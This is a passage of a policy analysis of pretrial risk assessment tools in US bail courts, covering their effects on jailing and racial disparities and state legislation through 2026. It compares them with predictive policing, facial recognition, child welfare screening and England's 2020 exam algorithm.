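Desmarais and colleagues argue that pretrial release increases when judges use the tools, and that the disappointing results come from judges who are unwilling to release people regardless of their score. Evidence from Kentucky supports this argument, as does *Triage Score*, the 2026 study by Imai, Shin and colleagues. In that study, Utah judges who saw the PSA report were less likely to set cash bail when release was recommended, though they still often did.

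But this argument holds only where the recommendations are more lenient than the judges. In Dane County, judges who followed them more closely would have imposed more cash bail. Nobody can predict whether following the recommendations will raise or lower the jail population without knowing the local rules and what judges were doing before.

Judges may also follow recommendations selectively. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little throughout. The timing suggests that the judges were protecting themselves from blame, and detaining more people seems to have improved safety little.

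Judges have other reasons to be wary of the scores. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of how judges use them in release decisions, points out that a score that misrepresents risk can make the official who relies on it seem less legitimate. A judge who expects to defend a decision in public may therefore prefer to base it on his own reasons.

Public opposition can also make a tool less useful. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission received more than 100 comments on a planned risk tool between 2017 and 2019, nearly all hostile, and removed its most controversial parts one at a time. By the time courts began using it in 2020, judges saw only a small box suggesting "Additional Information" for people rated low or high risk, without the score or which rating applied. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), based on interviews with 23 judges and other officials, found that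 judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. Some called it "useless", including judges who supported risk assessment in general. This was a sentencing tool, so the same reasons may not apply to bail.

### Racial gaps

Studies of Kentucky disagree about whether the tool affected racial disparities. Stevenson found no effect on disparities in detention after accounting for differences in regional trends. Other research, summarised by Pruss, found that the tool widened the racial gap in releases because judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

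Geography may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a state has two counties with 1,000 defendants each, and both release half of every racial group. The first county has 900 white defendants and 100 Black defendants, while the second has 500 of each. A new tool persuades judges in the first county to release 70 percent of everyone, but judges in the second ignore it. Statewide, 63 percent of white defendants are now released but only 53 percent of Black defendants, even though no judge treats the two groups differently. A researcher who compares trends within each county finds no effect on the racial gap, while one who compares statewide rates finds a large effect. Under either method, Black defendants in the second county are less likely to be released than white defendants in the first. If judges also override the tool more often for Black defendants than for white defendants in the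 same courtroom, geography cannot explain that difference.

New Jersey's reform reduced the number of people in jail but left the jails' racial make-up almost unchanged. Filter reports that the jails held about 3,000 fewer Black people, 1,500 fewer white people and 1,300 fewer Hispanic people. Black people made up about 52 percent of the decrease, but they were still 54 percent of those who remained. Supporters and critics could therefore both cite the reform.

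MDRC set up its *New Jersey Criminal Justice Reform Advancing Racial Equity (NJ CARE) Study* because there was "little rigorous evidence" on whether such reforms improve racial equity. The best evidence on the tool itself comes from Dane County. Officials there had become interested in risk assessment partly because of racial disparities, but the PSA neither narrowed nor widened them by any measure the researchers used. Imai and colleagues' early analysis did find signs of a growing gap between men and women, because the PSA report seemed to make the court more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

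### Missed court and rearrest

Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with Kentucky's small increase in releases. WHYY's *N.J. officials finally release data on bail reform. Their conclusion?* reports that both rates increased slightly in New Jersey after the reform. State court officials considered the figures a success because so many more people were free. Arnold Ventures reports no increase in either outcome in Mecklenburg County.

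A slight increase doesn't mean that anyone behaved worse. If a court that used to release 700 of every 1,000 defendants starts releasing 800, the extra 100 will tend to be people whom judges had considered riskier, and their release can raise the average. *Evaluating Firearm Violence After New Jersey’s Cash Bail Reform* found that the state had reduced jailing without worsening gun violence, the gravest risk.

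These studies suggest that a court can release more people with little or no increase in crime or missed hearings. They do not show that risk scores make this possible. None found an improvement close to the 24.7 percent in the New York simulation.

### What was known before the reversals

The New York estimates and the main Kentucky findings were public by the end of 2017. The American Judges Association posted Stevenson's abstract on 27 December, seven months before the civil rights groups' joint statement. Stevenson and Doleac's brief followed in November 2018, four months before the defenders weakened their endorsement. Organisations that followed the research could therefore have known early that the tools might do little by themselves.

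The Pretrial Justice Institute withdrew its support for the tools three months after the most favourable evaluation, Anderson and colleagues' study of New Jersey, came out in November 2019. The institute objected that the people who remained in New Jersey's jails were still disproportionately Black, an issue the study had left for a later report. It did not dispute that the number of people in jail had fallen.

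The reversals happened before any trial of the PSA was complete. Imai and colleagues published their preliminary results in December 2020, a month after California's vote, and the elections study and the final Dane County report followed in 2024. Supporters had expected better information to reduce jailing, while critics had feared that scores would increase jailing and widen racial gaps. Neither happened in Dane County, although the trial tested cash bail decisions and not preventive detention.

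The institute observed, more modestly, that releases had risen in some places but not in many others and that disparities had persisted. That observation has held up well, but it does not by itself mean that courts should abandon the tools. Pruss thinks they should, because the tools use up resources and have shown no benefit in practice. Desmarais and colleagues think the tools can still support wider reforms. New Jersey's results are consistent with both views, since nobody has tried the same reform there without the PSA.

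The institute and Dane County both acted before the trial's results were available. The county began giving judges the PSA report in every assessed case in January 2020, according to MDRC (2023), and the institute rejected all risk tools the next month. The final results came out four years later.

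## How legislatures and courts responded

Few lawmakers followed the civil rights groups and the Pretrial Justice Institute in rejecting risk tools. A few states repealed or stopped them, mostly because legislators thought too many people were going free. Other states kept using the tools but opened them to inspection or required regular validation. By 2026, six years after California's voters rejected Senate Bill 10, all 58 of the state's trial courts used a risk tool. Oklahoma, citing public safety, had just passed a law requiring them.

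### Repeals in Alaska and Utah

Alaska tied release closely to the risk score, then repealed the policy. Senate Bill 91, a 2016 law whose pretrial rules took effect in January 2018, required judges to release many low-scoring defendants without money bail. At first the tool counted only criminal history in Alaska, so a newcomer with a long record elsewhere could be scored as low risk. Later that year, legislators let judges consider out-of-state records. By then Mike Dunleavy was running for governor on a promise to repeal the law, which he blamed for rising crime. He won, and in 2019 the legislature passed House Bill 49, which gave judges back their discretion. Dunleavy signed it that July. Wenzelburger and König correctly date the repeal to 2019 under their map, but to 2020 in their text.

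Utah's repeal had less to do with the tool. House Bill 206, passed in 2020, required judges to set the least restrictive conditions that would work. Sheriffs and some prosecutors complained that dangerous people were getting out, and the legislature repealed the law in March 2021, less than six months after it took effect. Wenzelburger and König count this as the repeal of a pretrial tool. But Utah's courts had adopted the PSA before House Bill 206, and a court committee took up its annual review of the PSA in the same year as the repeal. The legislature passed a new pretrial law in a special session later in 2021.

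The legislators who passed these repeals in Alaska and Utah, like those who banned the PSA in Iowa, were worried about the people who were released. Although the repeals came around the time that reformers changed their minds, the civil rights groups had the opposite concern: they feared that scores would keep people in jail.

### Inspection and validation

Idaho's legislators responded to complaints about bias and secrecy with House Bill 118 (2019). Representative Greg Chaney's first draft would have barred courts from using a pretrial tool until someone had shown it to be free of bias against legally protected groups. Legislators dropped that requirement, and the final law instead lets the public inspect the data and records behind a tool and lets defendants see how staff calculated their scores. Companies cannot withhold this information by claiming a trade secret.

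Idaho's original test would have been hard to apply because the state would first have had to decide whether freedom from bias meant calibration or equal error rates, and a tool can rarely have both. The openness rule matters most for commercial products such as COMPAS, because the PSA's points are already public. The statute allows any tool that meets its conditions, although Wenzelburger and König list Idaho among the states that halted the spread of the tools.

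California responded with Senate Bill 36 (2019), the follow-up to Senate Bill 10 that Hertzberg had promised. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*, every pretrial agency that uses a tool had to validate it by 1 July 2021, must revalidate it at least every three years, and must publish its validation studies. The council reports each year on release outcomes and possible bias, and in January 2023 it published recommendations for reducing bias in pretrial decisions.

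The council has posted validation studies of four tools: the PSA, the Ohio Risk Assessment System's pretrial tool, and the original and revised versions of the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument. Senate Bill 36 survived the referendum because it was a separate law. It gives critics much of the testing and publicity they asked for in 2018, but it doesn't set an error rate at which a county must stop using its tool.

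### Illinois and the federal prisons

Illinois came closest to enacting what the critics wanted. Its Pretrial Fairness Act, passed in 2021, abolished cash bail and took effect in September 2023, after the state's Supreme Court upheld it. Judges may use a regularly validated tool to help choose release conditions, but they cannot keep someone in jail on the score alone. The defence gets the scoring system and can challenge the tool's validity. Prosecutors must request detention and prove the need for it by clear and convincing evidence.

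The five defender organisations had asked for similar protections, and Robinson and Koepke had proposed similar hearings. Illinois still let courts use the tools. That could satisfy reformers who accepted scores within a fair system, but it would have been only a partial success for the Pretrial Justice Institute, which by 2020 opposed any use of the tools.

In December 2018, Congress extended risk scoring to federal prisons through the First Step Act, which ordered the Justice Department to rate every prisoner's risk of reoffending. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes, or 15 if they have kept a minimum or low rating over two assessments. The credits let them move to home confinement or supervised release sooner. A prisoner with a steady low rating who completes 360 days of programmes earns 180 days of credit. One rated medium earns 120 days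 for the same work but generally can't use them until the rating falls.

The Leadership Conference and the ACLU opposed the House version of this bill in May 2018, partly because of the risk ratings. Both groups then signed the joint statement against pretrial tools. In December they urged senators to pass an amended version of the bill, which also shortened some mandatory sentences, and the Senate passed it 87 to 12. Their objection to risk scores was serious, but other provisions in a bill could outweigh it.

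### California after the referendum

California voters cancelled Senate Bill 10 by rejecting Proposition 25, but the existing tools stayed in place. The legislature had already put $75 million into pretrial pilot projects in 2019. It then funded a statewide programme, which received $70 million for July 2024 to June 2025, the year covered by the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026).

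Thirty-seven counties use the PSA or are moving to it. Ten use the Ohio tool, ten use a version of the Virginia tool, and one uses the revised California Pretrial Assessment, which is not among the four tools in the council's posted studies. Counties that chose the PSA told the council that it relies on data available at booking, needs no interview and saves staff time. These were administrative reasons, little influenced by the national argument about race and jailing.

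Most courts have to share the money with a county department, usually probation, and the local providers spent $42 million of it that year. Human Rights Watch had opposed Proposition 25 partly because it would give probation departments more money, but those departments got more money even though voters rejected the measure.

Cash bail also remained in use. The table shows how people arrested for new offences were released from jail while their cases were pending. It excludes Los Angeles, which was changing its computer system.

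| Type of release | Within two days | After two days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation from the jail, with a signed promise to appear | 128,231 | 3,841 | 132,072 |
| Bail | 70,038 | 12,351 | 82,389 |
| Judge's order, with a promise to appear | 20,408 | 23,848 | 44,256 |
| Judge's order, with monitoring | 8,819 | 13,687 | 22,506 |
| **All pretrial releases** | **227,496** | **53,727** | **281,223** |

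By the council's definitions, judges review a risk report before they order either kind of release. They released about 67,000 people this way, while about 82,000 got out on bail. In the first two days, more than twice as many people left on bail as on a judge's order, but after that, three times as many left on a judge's order as on bail. This is probably because people with money leave first and the rest wait for a hearing, which is the inequality that Senate Bill 10's original sponsors had set out to end.

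Pretrial staff produced 191,381 risk reports, compared with 521,564 bookings for new offences, or fewer than four reports for every ten bookings. Thirty-five courts let a judge decide before the first hearing, and 29 of those courts can release people at that stage.

Courts ordered monitoring in 50,938 cases, about 21 percent more than the year before, while assessments rose by about 12 percent. The faster growth in monitoring is consistent with critics' warning that scores would lead to more supervision. But the council also points to Proposition 36, a 2024 ballot measure that lets prosecutors charge some drug and theft cases as felonies and seems to be putting more people in jail for longer.

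The report includes little information on whether the programme works. Of about 50,000 monitoring cases that closed, 25,786 ended successfully and 13,286 ended badly, for example with a missed hearing, a new crime or a return to jail. Courts recorded the other 11,047 as "other/unknown". Two counties calculated their own failure rates. Each quarter in Solano, 12 to 19 percent of monitored people received a warrant for missing court, and 2 to 3 percent committed a new offence. Neither county compared its monitored people with similar defendants whose judges had no risk score, so the rates can't show what effect the tool had.

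California's Supreme Court also changed bail law without new legislation. In *In re Humphrey* (2021), decided a few months after the referendum, it unanimously required judges to consider what a defendant can afford when setting bail. Fresno County now attaches a financial questionnaire to its risk report so that judges can do this.

Budget cuts now threaten the programme more than critics do. Its funding fell to $63.95 million in 2025–26, and the council expected $48.95 million the next year. Courts said they would cut back on reviews before the first hearing and on assessments of what defendants can pay. Both could get people released sooner, and if courts cut them but keep producing risk scores, they will preserve the part of the system that reformers disliked most.

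### Oklahoma's Public Protection Act

Oklahoma's Senate gave final approval to Senate Bill 1618 on 14 May 2026 by 40 votes to 7, and the governor approved it a week later, according to FastDemocracy (2026), a site that tracks legislation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Accounts of what Oklahoma's Public Protection Act requires differ. According to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Public Protection Act Signed into Law* (2026), courts must consider validated risk assessments when they set release conditions, and officials must publish more about pretrial outcomes and reoffending. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills with mostly conservative state legislators, adds in *States Rapidly Advancing Wide-Ranging Bail Reform* (2026) that judges must document any departure from the assessment.

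Baggett (2026) reads the law more narrowly in *The 2026 Oklahoma Legislative Update*. Baggett, a retired official of the state's District Attorneys Council, summarised the enacted law for the criminal law section of the state bar. In this summary, only judicial districts with a pretrial release programme must use a "public safety report". The report may consider criminal history, drug use, ties to the community and the seriousness of the charge, and the resulting assessment must help determine release conditions. Baggett stresses that the word is "may" and not "shall", and doesn't mention a duty to explain departures. ALEC wrote while legislatures were still in session, so it may have described an earlier version.

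If Baggett is right, the law leaves districts a lot of freedom. The PSA uses little from the list of factors besides criminal history, so a district that wanted to use them all would need a different tool or information beyond the score. The 30-year-old with no record who is accused of murder would still get the lowest PSA scores, but the report to the judge could include the murder charge.

Representative Erick Harris, a Republican sponsor of the law, said it would stop "dangerous criminals from slipping through the cracks" and complained that courts had lacked consistent tools for identifying high-risk people before release. Senator Todd Gollihare, another Republican sponsor, said it would save lives. None of the sponsors' remarks in the House announcement mentioned people who stay in jail because they cannot afford bail.

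Right on Crime, a conservative criminal justice reform group, made a broader case in *Oklahoma Advances Risk Based Pretrial Decisions with Senate Bill 1618*. It argued that the assessment would help Oklahoma's judges use their existing power to deny bail on clear and convincing evidence of danger. The group also expected the law to prevent needless detention of low-risk people and limit bias. It cited a survey by CPAC, a conservative political organisation, in which 78 percent of Oklahoma voters supported using risk assessments to help decide who stays in jail. That wording invites agreement, because few people would object to a judge having more information.

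Nobody can tell yet whether the law will put more people in jail or fewer. As in Dane County, the effect will depend on whether judges are already stricter or more lenient than the tool.

### Virginia, Kentucky and Utah

Virginia made an administrative change. State law had required local pretrial officers to "investigate and interview" people in jail awaiting a bail hearing. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 526* (2026), the final form of Senate Bill 714, instead requires them to "conduct a risk assessment". Officers must still give the court a report with recommendations, but interviews become an optional service, offered when resources permit. The bill became law on 8 April 2026.

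Virginia had introduced a tool statewide in 2003, according to Wenzelburger and König, so the law mostly made an established practice part of the officers' duties. The law also makes it easier to use a tool like the PSA, which needs no interview. Without an interview, a judge may hear less about the defendant's job or family, which sceptics objected to when the PSA was spreading in 2015.

A more targeted Virginia bill had failed the year before. Senator Dave Marsden, a Democrat, wanted to require an evidence-based risk assessment before bail, but only for people arrested for a second or later violent felony. A Senate committee killed the bill 8 to 6, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *Admission to bail; risk assessment* (2025).

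House Bill 327, the Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to pretrial release* (2026), was the most ambitious of that year's bills and the closest to what reformers wanted in 2017. It would have used the risk score and the charge together to determine what a judge could do. The table gives the main rules, though some lesser charges have exceptions. The bill would also have let an officer refer to the judge anyone with a violent or sexual conviction in the past five years.

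| Charge | Low risk | Moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanor or lowest-level felony, not violent | Pretrial officer releases | Pretrial officer releases | Judge must release, can add conditions |
| More serious felony, not violent | Judge must release on standard conditions | Judge must release, can add conditions | Judge can release or hold for a hearing |
| More serious felony on an "enhanced scrutiny" list | Judge must release, can add conditions | Judge can release or hold for a hearing | Judge must hold for a hearing |
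| Violent or sexual offence | Judge can release or hold for a hearing | Judge must hold for a hearing | Judge must hold for a hearing |

A detention hearing would follow within five days. To keep the defendant in jail until trial, the judge would need clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would both protect the public and bring the defendant back to court. The court could set money bail only for a high-risk person who might miss court, was not dangerous and was not charged with a violent or sexual offence. It could not use bail to keep someone in jail.

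The 22-year-old arrested for theft would go home without paying, even if the tool rated him high risk, as long as the theft was a misdemeanor or lowest-level felony. His score would decide only whether he had to see a judge before his release and whether he got extra conditions. The score would matter far more to someone accused of a violent offence. A judge could release that person at once if the tool rated them low risk, but with a moderate rating they would have to stay in jail until the hearing, perhaps for five days. Critics of the tools had objected to letting a score keep people in jail, though here it would have done so only until the hearing.

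The bill also required officials to adjust the tool so that it predicted accurately for every racial group and minimised "disparate results". These aims can conflict, for the same reason that Idaho's test for bias would have been hard to apply, and the bill did not rank them.

Kentucky's *House Bill 327* (2026) never got a vote, and the legislature's page for it gives its last action as referral to the House Judiciary Committee on 20 January. The state's corrections department expected the bill to lower the pretrial jail population, according to a fiscal statement published by the Kentucky General Assembly. Republicans control the legislature, and all three sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026). Much the same bill had reached that committee in 2025 and had stalled even earlier in 2024, so its return in 2026 is poor evidence of renewed interest.

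In Utah, Representative Matt MacPherson proposed studying the tools again. The Utah Legislature's *Bail Amendments* (2026) (House Bill 593, as introduced) would have created a task force to consider risk assessment tools "for potential use" in release decisions and report by September 2027. Its eight members would have been two legislators and one representative each from probation and parole, the court administration, a pretrial programme, the sheriffs, the defence lawyers and the prosecutors. The bill reserved no seat for people who had been through the system, although the groups behind the 2018 joint statement had wanted them to have a say in such decisions.

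The same bill would have tightened the rules for release without waiting for the study. If there was substantial evidence against a habitual offender, the judge would have had to impose a stronger condition than a promise to return, such as electronic monitoring or secured bail. The House passed a substitute version on 3 March, but the Senate never took it up, according to the Utah Legislature's *1st Sub. H.B. 593, Bail Amendments* (2026).

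### From releasing people to detaining them

The Harris–Paul bill and the early versions of Senate Bill 10 included risk tools as part of a plan to jail fewer people, whereas Oklahoma's sponsors presented them as a way to keep dangerous people in jail. ALEC likewise describes risk assessment as part of a "counterreaction" to bail systems it considers too permissive, and says high-profile crimes have intensified the effort. Its main example is the killing of Iryna Zarutska on public transport in Charlotte, North Carolina, by a repeat offender whom a court had released without bail.

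The change in who promotes the tools and why is real but easy to exaggerate. The tools' early supporters mostly emphasised jailing fewer low-risk people, while Oklahoma's legislators emphasised holding dangerous ones. But the Laura and John Arnold Foundation was already promising in 2015 that the tools would catch dangerous people. Kentucky's sponsors still had the original aim, and Virginia's new law doesn't clearly serve either purpose.

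Most recent measures to tighten pretrial release also do not use risk scores. ALEC describes risk assessment as one of the "more modest" approaches. West Virginia banned release on recognizance in felony cases, and Texas amended its constitution to let judges deny bail for certain violent and sexual offences. ALEC's own model bill, the SECURE Act, would require secured bail for the release of people who have a recent violent felony conviction and either an earlier one or a history of jumping bail or escaping. These measures sort people by charge and record. Robinson and Koepke had also wanted fixed rules based on the charge, but intended them to release most people.

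The R Street Institute, which had backed the Harris–Paul bill in 2018, recommended in *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026) that states replace schedules that set bail by offence with a required, validated assessment at the earliest bail decision. It also recommended letting staff use the results to release eligible people before they see a judge. It adopted two of the critics' demands, that a score never be the sole basis for detention and that courts revalidate their tools regularly. It cited New Jersey's statute as a model for requiring the tools and California's Senate Bill 36 as a model for revalidating them.

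Oklahoma also departs from the pattern in Wenzelburger and König's comparison of the 50 states, which found that states under full Democratic control were more likely to use a tool statewide. They inferred that Republicans were reluctant to swap "tough on crime" politics for a "smart on crime" approach, which promised to cut jailing and its costs without looking lenient. Their study covers the 2000s and 2010s. In 2026 Oklahoma, under full Republican control, adopted the tools and presented them as tough on crime, which suggests that Republicans had been wary of leniency more than of algorithms. Virginia, where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers, fits the older pattern. Two states are too few to show that the party difference has disappeared.

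### How many states

Laws in at least four states require a risk assessment before trial in some or all cases: Kentucky, New Jersey, Virginia and, from January 2027, Oklahoma. Kentucky's existing law, which House Bill 327 would have rewritten, already requires judges to consider the assessment. Every court in California uses a tool, although voters rejected the law that would have required all of them to.

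Wenzelburger and König's map shows only statewide adoptions up to 2019, from Virginia in 2003 to Rhode Island and others in 2018. A count of states where any court uses a tool would be much higher, since places such as Dane County and Multnomah County adopted theirs locally. A state can also move between categories without much changing in its courtrooms. Utah appears in the study as a state that repealed its tool, yet Utah judges supplied the evidence for one of the main experiments on the PSA.

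## Whether other algorithmic tools followed the same course

American police and child protection agencies adopted prediction tools in the same years as bail courts did, and many of the same groups objected. If those tools also went from praise to rejection, the reversal probably came from something the tools or their critics had in common. If they did not, the politics of bail probably explains more of it. The algorithm used to grade exams in England in 2020 offers a contrast, because the public turned against it before the government did.

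### Predictive policing

Predictive policing uses data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. Santa Cruz, California, began forecasting places in 2011 with software later sold as PredPol. The software adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, on the theory that one burglary makes another nearby more likely for a while. The City of Santa Cruz's *Predictive Policing* records that Time magazine named the programme one of the year's best inventions and that ABC, NBC and CNN featured it. That August, the New York Times covered it under the headline "Sending the Police Before There's a Crime", which MIT Sloan Management Review's *Predictive Policing* quotes.

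The federal government also encouraged the idea. It paid seven agencies to develop forecasting models in 2009 and backed trials in Chicago and Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2011, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. Even supporters were a little uneasy. A senior Justice Department official told the first national symposium on the subject that friends had mentioned the film "Minority Report" when they heard about it, Thomas (2024) reports in *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures*.

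On 31 August 2016, 17 groups published a joint statement against the crime-forecasting products then on sale. They argued that police data are too biased and incomplete to produce fair forecasts, and that vendors were hiding how their products worked. The press release, Common Dreams' *Civil Rights and Tech Advocates Sound Alarm on Racial Bias* (2016), lists the Leadership Conference, the ACLU, the NAACP, the Center for Media Justice and the Media Mobilizing Project among the signatories. Upturn, which helped develop the 2018 statement on bail, published a report the same day.

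Eleven months later, the senators behind the Harris–Paul bill listed the first three of those groups as its supporters. These groups had already endorsed the argument about biased police data, so it is unlikely that they turned against pretrial tools in 2018 because they had just discovered the problem. That makes it more likely that they had tolerated the tools in order to end cash bail.

Police departments began to abandon the tools soon afterwards, often because they did not seem to work. Chicago spent $3.8 million in federal grants on models that scored people's risk of shooting someone or being shot, then shut them down in 2019. The Chicago Office of Inspector General published its *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* in January 2020 and, in announcing it, cited unreliable scores, badly trained officers and a lack of controls. The ACLU of Illinois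 said that a study had already found the models ineffective.

Los Angeles used PredPol to predict where crime would occur and Operation LASER to score individuals. The police department's inspector general could not isolate the effect of either programme. Law360 Canada reports that officers spent 41 percent more time in the predicted areas in 2018 than in 2017, while vehicle crime fell by only 3 percent. That comparison is weak, because nobody knows how crime would have changed without the patrols, and two systems for logging officers' time gave very different figures. The department ended LASER in 2019. It ended its PredPol contract in 2020, citing pandemic budget cuts.

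Santa Cruz, the first adopter of predictive policing software, reversed course years before it banned the technology. KQED's *Are California Police Departments Quietly Backing Away from Predictive Policing?* explains that the police stopped using the software in 2017, when Andy Mills became chief. Mills supported the council's unanimous ban in June 2020, saying that the forecasts had put officers in conflict with residents. New Orleans and Oakland passed restrictions over the next seven months, according to NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*.

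The most detailed evidence of bias came later still. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed PredPol's actual predictions and found that they fell more heavily on poorer areas and on areas with more Black and Latino residents. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies the subject, told the reporters that nobody had done such an analysis before. PredPol's chief executive had said in 2020 that the software never used arrests or drug offences, only crimes with a clear victim. That answers part of the 2016 statement, because an officer does not decide whether a burglary victim calls the police. But people in some neighbourhoods report crime more readily than people in others.

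The Markup later checked more than 23,000 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. This is weaker evidence against the software than it seems, because any forecast about one small area on one shift will usually be wrong. The fair test is whether the software predicted crime better than a simple map of past crimes.

Predictive policing has continued despite its bad reputation. *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (Spitler 2026) describes vendors who still promise police that they can pinpoint likely crime locations. According to *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque 2026), the US Border Patrol scans licence-plate records for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags cars to be stopped. A September 2026 story on Techdirt's *Predictive policing* page describes Border Patrol units that also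 analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police. R Street, which also favours pretrial tools, thinks predictive policing holds promise if agencies confirm that it works.

### Facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a photograph with a database and returns likely matches. It does not predict anything about a person's future. Police wanted it for finding suspects, and no reform coalition seems to have promoted it as a way to make policing fairer, so there was less early praise to reverse.

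In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police from using facial recognition, because officials feared that such tools were too intrusive, Mehrotra (2019) reported in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*. Boston and Portland followed, and California imposed a temporary moratorium on the software in police body cameras, according to the Rutgers Policy Lab (2026). Minneapolis passed its ban in February 2021 and also forbade officers to ask the county sheriff to run searches for them. They had used the county's system 237 times in five years, according to Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police*.

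Some of these restrictions lasted only a year or two. Virginia approved a ban on local police use of facial recognition in 2021 and ended it in July 2022. New Orleans restored police use the same month, after homicide reports had risen 67 percent in two years. In 2025 The Washington Post reported that *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras*. Baltimore let its moratorium end, and council members there proposed public hearings and regular reports instead. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributes the retreat to both crime and lobbying by the technology's developers.

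California Assemblyman Phil Ting changed sides in the opposite direction from the bail reformers. He worked with the ACLU on the body-camera moratorium, then sponsored a bill to let police use facial recognition, subject to rules. The ACLU opposed the bill, according to Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*.

Milwaukee moved back towards a ban in February 2026. More than 60 residents attended a hearing of the city's police oversight commission, where they learned that officers were still using facial recognition software while the department drafted a policy for it. The ACLU of Wisconsin had examined 16 cases that the police had chosen as success stories, and in a handful of them the police reports did not mention facial recognition. Less than 24 hours after the hearing, the police chief banned the software until the department had a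 policy. *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (Holmes, 2026) reports that the police union objected. The commission could not have ordered the ban itself, because the state legislature had taken away its power to make police policy.

Residents at the hearing complained that the software misidentifies Black people and that it lets the government track everyone. Only the first complaint resembles the argument over risk scores, and it is easier to fix because testers can check whether two photographs show the same person but not what a detained defendant would have done if released. Better software could shrink the racial gap in false matches, but it would also make tracking people easier, so people who object mainly to surveillance would have no reason to welcome it.

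### Child welfare screening

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, county staff decide whether to investigate reports that a child may be neglected. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that predicts, based on county records, how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home. The highest scores trigger an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it.

Hurley (2018) wrote sympathetically about the tool in the New York Times Magazine article *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?* The developers had found that, without a score, staff investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk families and ignored 27 percent of the highest-risk families. A lawyer for the ACLU of Pennsylvania cautiously praised the county for using the score only to decide which calls to investigate, not which children to remove.

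Criticism arrived at almost the same time. Within a week, the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), which campaigns against removing children from their families needlessly, called the article a "whitewash" in *New York Times Magazine on predictive analytics in child welfare* (2018). Eubanks (2018) published *A Child Abuse Prediction Model Fails Poor Families* in Wired that month. Pretrial tools, by contrast, received several years of mostly friendly coverage before their critics got comparable attention.

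Four years later, the Associated Press brought racial disparities to a wider public. *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) drew on research from Carnegie Mellon University, which found that the early scores marked 32.5 percent of reported Black children for a "mandatory" investigation, compared with 20.8 percent of white children. It also found that staff, who disagreed with the scores about a third of the time, reduced the disparity the tool alone would have produced. County officials called the calculation hypothetical. The researchers later responded to what Allegheny County, on its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, calls inaccuracies in the story.

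A newer study, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), is much more favourable. It compared decisions before and after the county adopted the tool. Before adoption, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool cut that gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or nearly half.

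Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool, and an earlier unpublished analysis by the developers had found no significant effect on the disparity in investigations, so the new result deserves a check by outsiders. Its interpretation also depends on what counts as success. Cases that staff wrongly dismissed fell by 22 percent among white children and 11 percent among Black children, which suggests that the gap narrowed partly because the county investigated more high-risk white families. NCCPR, which thinks agencies already break up too many families, would be unlikely to call that progress. A "wrongly dismissed" case is one in which the authorities removed the child within six months, so the measure depends on the agency's own later decisions, much as rearrest depends on those of the police.

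Agencies made different choices well before this study appeared:

- Illinois ended its contract for another prediction tool around the end of 2017, although the head of its child welfare department still believed in the method.
- California spent $195,273 on developing a model and then abandoned it.
- Larimer County, Colorado, tested a version of the Allegheny tool and planned to show families their scores, which Allegheny does not do.
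- Oregon told staff in May 2022, weeks after the Associated Press story, that it would drop its algorithm.

Oregon's timing suggests that publicity mattered, but *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) quotes a spokesman who said that officials had long been considering a new screening process. The state's algorithm included a "fairness correction" for race, and officials would not say what disparities, if any, had persuaded them to replace it.

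Allegheny still uses its tool, and a federal lawsuit may soon test it. The disabled parents who brought the suit say a caseworker told them their child was removed because "the machine" had labelled them high-risk. A judge has refused to dismiss the case, NCCPR (2026) reports. The federal government has begun promoting such tools. The Administration for Children and Families' *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) recommended predictive models in March, and in May the agency offered states $6 million in grants to try them. Nebraska has won one.

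Risk scores in child welfare may change decisions less than supporters or critics expect. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores and seldom changed a decision to match an extreme one. Like many bail judges, they disregarded the scores because they thought they knew more about the case, not because they objected to the tool on principle.

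### England's exam grades

In 2020 the pandemic closed England's schools and the government cancelled exams. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to submit a grade for each pupil and to rank the pupils in each subject. For most classes, Ofqual then replaced the teachers' grades with grades calculated from the school's recent results, adjusted for the current pupils' earlier exam results. It assigned these grades in rank order. If the calculation gave a school two A grades in chemistry, the two top-ranked pupils got them, and the third did not get an A, however good she was. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools because they have more such classes.

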